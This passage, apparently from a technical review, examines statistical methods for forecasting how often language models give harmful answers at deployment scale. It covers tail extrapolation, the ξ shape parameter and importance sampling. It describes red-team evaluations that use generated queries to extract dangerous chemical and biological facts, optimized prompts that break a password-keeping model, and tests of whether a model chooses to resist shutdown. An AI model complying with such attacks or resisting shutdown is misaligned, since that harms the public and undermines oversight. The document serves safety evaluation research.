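The other 99% of queries have p below 10⁻⁶ and could together cause up to 990 failures. If ξ is 0.5, they may well cause most of the total, and an average over the 1,000 test queries would be a better guide to that total than any extrapolation. If ξ is 1.5, a sample of 1,000 contains on average only one query from the part of the distribution that causes nearly all the failures, so the sample average will usually be far too low.

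The exponential tail of ψ combines both cases. With σ = 0.2, p grows locally like n raised to the power 0.2·|ln p|. This exponent is 2.8 at p = 10⁻⁶ and falls to 1 at p = 0.007, where |ln p| = 5. Queries near p = 0.007, at about the one-in-16,000 level, contribute the most expected failures. The whole tail contributes about 2,400 expected failures in a billion queries. Of these, 94% come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, but only 7% from queries rarer than one in a million. The worst query has p = 0.58, so it contributes less than one expected failure if a user asks it once.

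This total also depends on the shape of ψ. With the same threshold and scale, the riskiest 1% of queries would cause about 200 failures if ξ = −0.3, 760 if ξ = −0.1, 8,700 if ξ = 0.1 and 59,000 if ξ = 0.3.

The worst query matters when people can repeat it. A user who finds a query with p = 0.58 can expect a harmful answer within two tries, and can share the query with others. To estimate how common such queries are, Jones and colleagues also forecast the behaviour frequency, the share of queries with p above a chosen level. In the example with ξ = 0, about one query in 780,000 has p above 0.1, and one in 315 million has p above 0.5. Their third measure, the aggregate risk, is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once. They calculate it by simulation, taking p from the test sample for ordinary queries and from the extrapolated tail for those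 rarer than one in m.

A rare type of query can change the worst score while hardly affecting the total number of failures. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of one prompt in a hundred million that makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A billion queries would include about ten such prompts. If each had p close to 1, they would add only about ten failures to the 2,400, but would raise the worst p from 0.58 to nearly 1. A test set of 1,000 queries would almost certainly contain none of them, so they would not affect the estimate of ξ.

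## Do measured language-model scores have the tails that the extrapolation assumes?

A straight-line forecast of the elicitation score ψ is accurate only if ψ has an exponential tail and the tested queries include the kinds that will produce the highest scores. Real scores often come close enough to meeting these conditions that the forecast is correct to within an order of magnitude or two. But the published tests extrapolate by a factor of about a thousand at most, and some scores clearly deviate from a straight line.

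### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out one harmful fact. They fixed a sentence stating that fact and computed its probability p after each query, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models. They split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and non-overlapping "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For each pair, they fitted a line to the ten highest ψ scores in the test set and compared its forecast with the highest p in the deployment set.

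The baseline forecast is the expected maximum of a normal distribution fitted to all the ψ scores in the test set. The next table gives average errors in orders of magnitude. The last two rows are for test sets of 1,000, and the third row uses the probability of a single key word instead of the whole sentence.

| | Straight line | Normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the worst query's p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
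| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in the share of queries above a chosen p | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Error in the aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.4 orders on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. With 1,000 test queries, the error was about the same for 90,000 deployment queries as for 10,000. But only one split with 90,000 deployment queries fits into 100,000, so the error for 90,000 comes from few forecasts.

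The researchers compare the share of forecasts that were too low with 50%, but fairer benchmarks are 63% for the line and about 43% for the normal fit. The line forecasts Q(n), which the largest of n scores exceeds 63% of the time, so a perfect forecast would be too low in 63% of tests. The line was too low in only 34%, so it tended to overshoot. The benchmark for the normal fit is lower because the largest score exceeds its expected value about 43% of the time when the distribution has a Gumbel limit. The normal fit was too low in 72% of tests, so it tended to undershoot.

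The forecasts were more accurate when the probabilities were larger. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, which are a developer's instructions to the model. One of the two options in each question was an undesirable action, such as resisting a shutdown. In forecasting the highest probability of choosing that option, the line had an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude and the normal fit had 0.12. When the researchers averaged each system prompt's answers over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

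A language model generated all these queries from a few fixed instructions, so the test and deployment sets contained the same kinds of query. Real traffic is more varied, and a test set may miss the rare kinds of query.

### What beating the normal fit shows

The comparison cannot test whether ξ is zero, because the normal distribution is also in the Gumbel domain and so both methods assume the same limiting shape. They differ in curvature at finite sample sizes, where the normal has a negative local shape. The normal is also fitted to all the scores, and the line only to the top ten.

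Curvature alone would have made little difference at these sample sizes. If ψ were exactly normal, a line drawn from the true Q(1,000) with the true local slope would put Q(90,000) at 4.43 standard deviations above the mean, instead of the correct 4.24. The normal fit probably did worse because its mean and standard deviation are determined by the bulk of the scores, which gives little information about the highest ones. A tail with a ξ of 0.1 or −0.1 could have produced the same ranking of the two methods.

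A more direct test would fit a GPD to the same high scores and check whether a nonzero ξ improves the forecast. Jones and colleagues mention testing the fit of each type of extreme value distribution as future work. An 80% chance of detecting a ξ of 0.1 or −0.1 requires about 780 excesses, because the standard error of the estimated ξ is about 1/√k for k excesses when ξ is near zero. With ten excesses, the test would reliably detect only a ξ of about 0.9 or more.

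### The analogy with training

Jones and colleagues expect ξ = 0 by analogy with scaling laws, the power laws that link a language model's training loss to computation. With n queries in place of computation and −ln p for the best query in place of the loss, the analogy gives

−ln(−ln max p) ≈ a·ln n + b.

The left-hand side is the largest ψ among n queries. For independent queries, its growth depends only on the tail of ψ, and an exponential tail makes it grow in proportion to ln n. The formula therefore restates the assumption of an exponential tail, and the only support for that assumption is the analogy between training and drawing queries. But the two processes are quite different. Each training step changes the model in a direction that reduces the loss, whereas drawing another query leaves the model unchanged and doesn't use the earlier queries.

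Even a close analogy would not settle the value of ξ. Many scaling laws include a constant for the loss that no amount of training removes. With such a floor L, the formula becomes

−ln Q(n) = L + c·n^(−β),

where c and β are positive and Q(n) is the tail quantile of p. As n grows, p approaches a ceiling of e^(−L), and ψ approaches −ln L with a gap that shrinks like n^(−β). The tail of ψ then has ξ = −β instead of 0. If L were 0.5, no query could have p above 0.61.

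The paper also appeals to the limit theorem, but the theorem allows any value of ξ and, as explained earlier, does not justify extrapolating further and further from a fixed sample.

### Probabilities counted from samples

A single fixed sentence misses other wordings of the same harmful answer, so Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key word. They drew 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced any success. The forecast's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for using the highest p in the test set. When the highest p was below 0.5 in the test set but above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of cases.

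A count out of 100 can only give p = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, which become minus infinity, −1.53 and −1.36 on the ψ scale. Several of the ten highest scores may therefore be tied. Strictly speaking, such a discrete score has no extreme value limit. The count also varies by chance, and that variation can look like a tail.

Suppose that all 1,000 test queries have the same true p of 0.001. About 95 of them will show at least one success in 100 tries, and about five will show two. The ten highest scores are then roughly five at 0.02 and five at 0.01. The line fitted to these scores forecasts a worst p of 0.09 for 10,000 queries, although the true p of every query is 0.001. The highest count among 10,000 such queries would most likely be three successes in 100 tries, a score of 0.03.

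Scoring the top queries again with fresh responses would remove this luck from the estimates. The researchers also suggest using fewer samples by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to score among the highest.

### Where the forecast error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out how the error of the straight-line forecast splits into parts. Let m be the number of test queries and n the number of deployment queries. The forecast minus the actual highest score is

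ranking noise + curvature − missing kinds + remainder.

The natural unit for each part is the local scale r(Q(m)), the slope of Q(n) against ln n at the edge of the sample.

**Ranking noise** arises because the method plots the highest scores at fixed positions, but their true levels are random. It includes the upward bias mentioned earlier. In units of the local scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. For a line through ten scores, the average noise is 0.28 when n = 2m, 0.79 when n = 10m, 1.5 when n = 100m and 2.3 when n = 1,000m. For large m, the average is about 0.318·ln(n/m) + 0.061.

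At a millionfold extrapolation, this formula gives 4.5. If the tail is exponential, the average forecast would then be the highest score expected among about 86n queries instead of n. In the earlier example with a scale of 0.2 and a billion queries, the forecast of ψ would be 1.0 above the true Q(n) on average, which raises p from 0.58 to 0.82.

Schwarzer and Niekum give adjusted positions that remove this bias exactly, but most of the error is random. With ten fitted scores, m = 44 and n = 891, the mean squared error is 10.4 squared units, of which the bias contributes 1.0. The adjusted positions reduce the total to about 7. Any forecast from the ten highest scores that shifts and stretches along with them has a mean squared error of at least 5.1, of which 1.6 comes from the randomness of the future maximum.

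A mean squared error of 10.4 means a typical error of 3.2 local scales, or about 0.65 on the ψ scale if the local scale is 0.2. A query with a true p of 0.001 could then have a forecast anywhere from 0.000002 to 0.03. Errors of one or two orders of magnitude, like those in the tests with fixed sentences, can therefore occur even when the tail is exactly exponential.

Curvature makes the forecast too high for tails lighter than exponential and too low for heavier ones, as in the earlier normal and lognormal examples. The local shape r′(Q(m)) is the relative change in the slope of Q(n) per unit of ln n. It tends to zero for smooth tails with ξ = 0, so the error from curvature becomes small compared with the ranking noise as m grows, though it may still be large at ordinary sample sizes.

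For a Pareto tail, r′ stays at 1/α however large m is, and for a bounded tail such as the uniform it stays at a negative constant. The slope therefore keeps changing at the same relative rate, and the higher-order changes that the curvature part leaves out persist too. The remainder includes these changes, so it never becomes small in units of the local scale.

A simple case shows why. If a line touches a GPD tail at Q(m), its error at Q(10m) in local scales is

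ln 10 − (10^ξ − 1)/ξ.

This is 0 for an exponential tail, −1.16 for a Pareto tail with α = 3 and 1.40 for a uniform tail, for any m. Fitting the line to ten scores makes the forecast worse, because the line then also depends on the slope farther down the tail. In simulations with m = 5,000 and n = 50,000, Schwarzer and Niekum found a remainder of about −0.7 local scales for Pareto data and 5.7 for uniform data. The remainder was within 0.05 of zero for the exponential, lognormal and similar tails. In total, the uniform forecast was too high by about 12 local scales.

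**Missing kinds** of query can only make the forecast too low. If a share ε of queries belongs to a rare, risky kind, the chance that the test set contains none and the deployment set contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

If a fraction ε = 0.0032 of prompts is of a rare kind, there is an 82% chance that a test set of m = 44 prompts contains none of them while a deployment of n = 891 prompts contains at least one. These numbers come from an experiment in which a model plays a game of keeping a password secret. An algorithm had optimized the rare prompts to break the model. When the test set contains none of them, the top ten scores describe only the ordinary prompts, and neither using more of the top scores nor fitting a GPD can recover information about the rare ones.

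A related problem occurs when test and deployment queries come from different distributions. In the password game, the researchers drew the test set only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment set from the others, and the mean squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by common measures of overall difference and still have arbitrarily different values of Q(n) at a large enough n. This is possible because a change that affects only two queries in n barely alters the whole distribution but can determine the worst score.

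### Forecasts on real user prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts from conversations labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

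They illustrate the problem with the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. They extrapolated a line through the 50 highest of 250 scores by a factor of only eight, to 2,050 further prompts, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The researchers picked this example to show a large error, but eight of their 40 sets of prompts had larger underestimates.

Other scores from the same collection gave the opposite error. The next table shows the average error, in local scales, of a line through the ten highest scores when n = 10m. An exactly exponential tail would give 0.79 in every cell.

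| Score | m = 1,000 | m = 5,000 | m = 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 0.58 | 1.85 | 0.99 |
| Probability of an offensive first word | −2.53 | 0.35 | 3.38 |
| Toxicity according to a classifier | 1.09 | 2.46 | 0.95 |
| Average surprise per word piece | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Total surprise of the reply | 1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

"Surprise" here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the 0.6-billion-parameter model gave to the text. Only the average surprise moves steadily towards the exponential value. For the offensive first word, the forecast is far too low with 1,000 prompts and far too high with 25,000, so a test at one sample size is little help in estimating the error at another.

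Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that three of these scores approach an upper limit just beyond the levels that the test set reaches, and that the extrapolated line continues past this limit. The hazard rates rise near the highest scores, as they would for a bounded tail, but Schwarzer and Niekum concede that the errors vary too much with m to confirm this.

The researchers' own remedy is to fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error, instead of changing the forecast. This divided the squared error by about 60 in the password game. On the toxic prompts, a fine-tuning run that barely changed the model divided it by 3.2. Earlier runs on these prompts had ruined the models, whose replies consisted mostly of asterisks, and the researchers did not count the improved forecasts from those runs. Since fine-tuning can make a tail fit the extrapolation better, it can presumably also make the fit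 worse, so a developer who has checked the forecast on one version of a model would have to check it again after further training.

### Heavy tails that depend on the scale

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated ξ and asked whether it distinguishes models with similar average scores. Four open-weight models, each with 3 to 12 billion parameters, completed the same 30,000 prompts from a standard toxicity benchmark. The Detoxify classifier then gave each completion a probability of being toxic. Unlike an elicitation probability, which measures how often a query produces a bad response, this score rates a single response.

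A GPD fitted to the top 5% of these probabilities gave ξ between 0.91 and 1.21 for the four models, which would mean an extremely heavy tail. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the GPD for three of them. After the probabilities were converted to log-odds, the fits to the top 1% passed for all four models, and the estimates of ξ fell to the values below.

| Model | ξ of the probability, top 5% | ξ of the log-odds, top 1% | 95% interval for the log-odds |
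|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 | −0.23 to 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21 | −0.18 | −0.27 to −0.09 |

The change of scale from log-odds to probability explains the ξ estimates near +1. Most scores in the tail were far below 1, and in that range an exponential tail of the log-odds with a mean excess of 0.9 is a power law with ξ = 0.9 for the probability. Zhou instead attributes the heavy-tail estimates to scores that pile up just below 1. That explains a different estimate, ξ = −1.01 for the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's probabilities, but not the values near +1.

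The log-odds results only partly support the assumption that ξ = 0. Two of the four intervals exclude zero, and both lie below it. The top 1% of 30,000 scores also gives only 300 excesses, fewer than the study's preset minimum of 500. Across thresholds from the top 30% to the top 1.5%, each model's estimates of ξ had a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.19. Differences of that size completely changed the outcome of the earlier forecast for a billion queries.

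### Checks that rejected every difference

Before comparing the tails of two models, Zhou required the pair to pass five checks.

1. The average scores had to be equal within a set tolerance.
2. So did the averages of the highest tenth of the scores.
3. Each model needed at least 500 excesses.
4. A goodness-of-fit test had to accept the GPD for both models.
5. Each estimate of ξ had to change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moved by two percentage points either way.

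A pair that passed then needed ξ values that differed by more than 0.10 and had non-overlapping confidence intervals. None of the six pairs met all the conditions. Only Qwen and the larger Llama were close enough in both averages, and their ξ values differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals.

Two results that looked convincing at first did not pass all of these checks. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts and only 100 excesses per condition, adding random noise to the Qwen model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009. The second result was a difference of 0.139 in ξ between Qwen and the larger Llama, with the threshold set at the top 3%. It passed every check except the one on moving the threshold.

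Zhou also rescored the completions by how improbable they were under a judge model. This score has no upper bound, but the goodness-of-fit test rejected the GPD for every model at every threshold tried.

The study had limited power to detect differences between models. An ordinary test needs about 15.7/d² excesses per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in ξ, or 1,570 when d = 0.1. The study's stricter rule would detect a true difference of 0.1 only about 46% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models' tails have the same shape. It does give strong reason not to estimate ξ from one threshold on one scale.

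### A model that fixes the tail in advance

Some researchers avoid estimating the tail by assuming a distribution for p. Mingqian Feng and colleagues, whose work Zhou summarizes, use a Beta distribution to predict how often an attacker succeeds after many tries at the same query. If p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, its upper tail has ξ = −1/b, and ψ has an exponential tail with scale 1/b. The assumption therefore makes the straight-line forecast correct in the limit without any check against the high scores.

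The Beta model may still suit its original purpose of predicting the share of queries that resist N tries. That share is the average of (1 − p)^N, which falls like N^(−a) for large N. It depends on how many queries have p near zero, and data on repeated failures are direct evidence of that. The upper tail of p depends on b, which a fit may estimate mostly from ordinary queries.

With a = 1 and b = 50, the average p is about 2% and S(p) = (1 − p)^50, so about one query in a billion has p above 0.34. If one query in ten million had p close to 1, the average would hardly change and the fit would look as good as before. But about a hundred of them would appear in a billion queries, and the worst p would be close to 1.

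### Checking forecasts with importance sampling

Forecasts for a billion queries are hard to check directly because that means scoring a billion queries, so Jones and colleagues stopped at 90,000 for most tests. Importance sampling can check the forecasts with fewer queries. The analyst samples risky kinds of query more often than users would send them, then weights each result by the frequency of that kind of query among users divided by its frequency in the sample.

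Suppose a kind of query makes up one in 100 million real queries, and the analyst makes it 1% of a sample of 10,000. The sample then contains 100 of these queries, each with a weight of one in a million. If 30 of them score above x and nothing else does, the estimate of S(x) is 30 × 10⁻⁶/10,000, or three in a billion. A forecaster who extrapolated from only 1,000 ordinary queries could compare the result with this estimate.

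Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared importance sampling with extrapolation on fixed language models. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a rare output occurs rather than the highest risk of any single query. The importance-sampling weights could also be used to estimate Q(n), which would test whether the tail of ψ stays straight far beyond the range of an ordinary test set.

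The method needs the true frequency of each kind of query, and any error in that frequency carries over in full to the estimate. It also misses any kind of query that the sampling scheme never produces. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, for instance when the system under test can act in the world.
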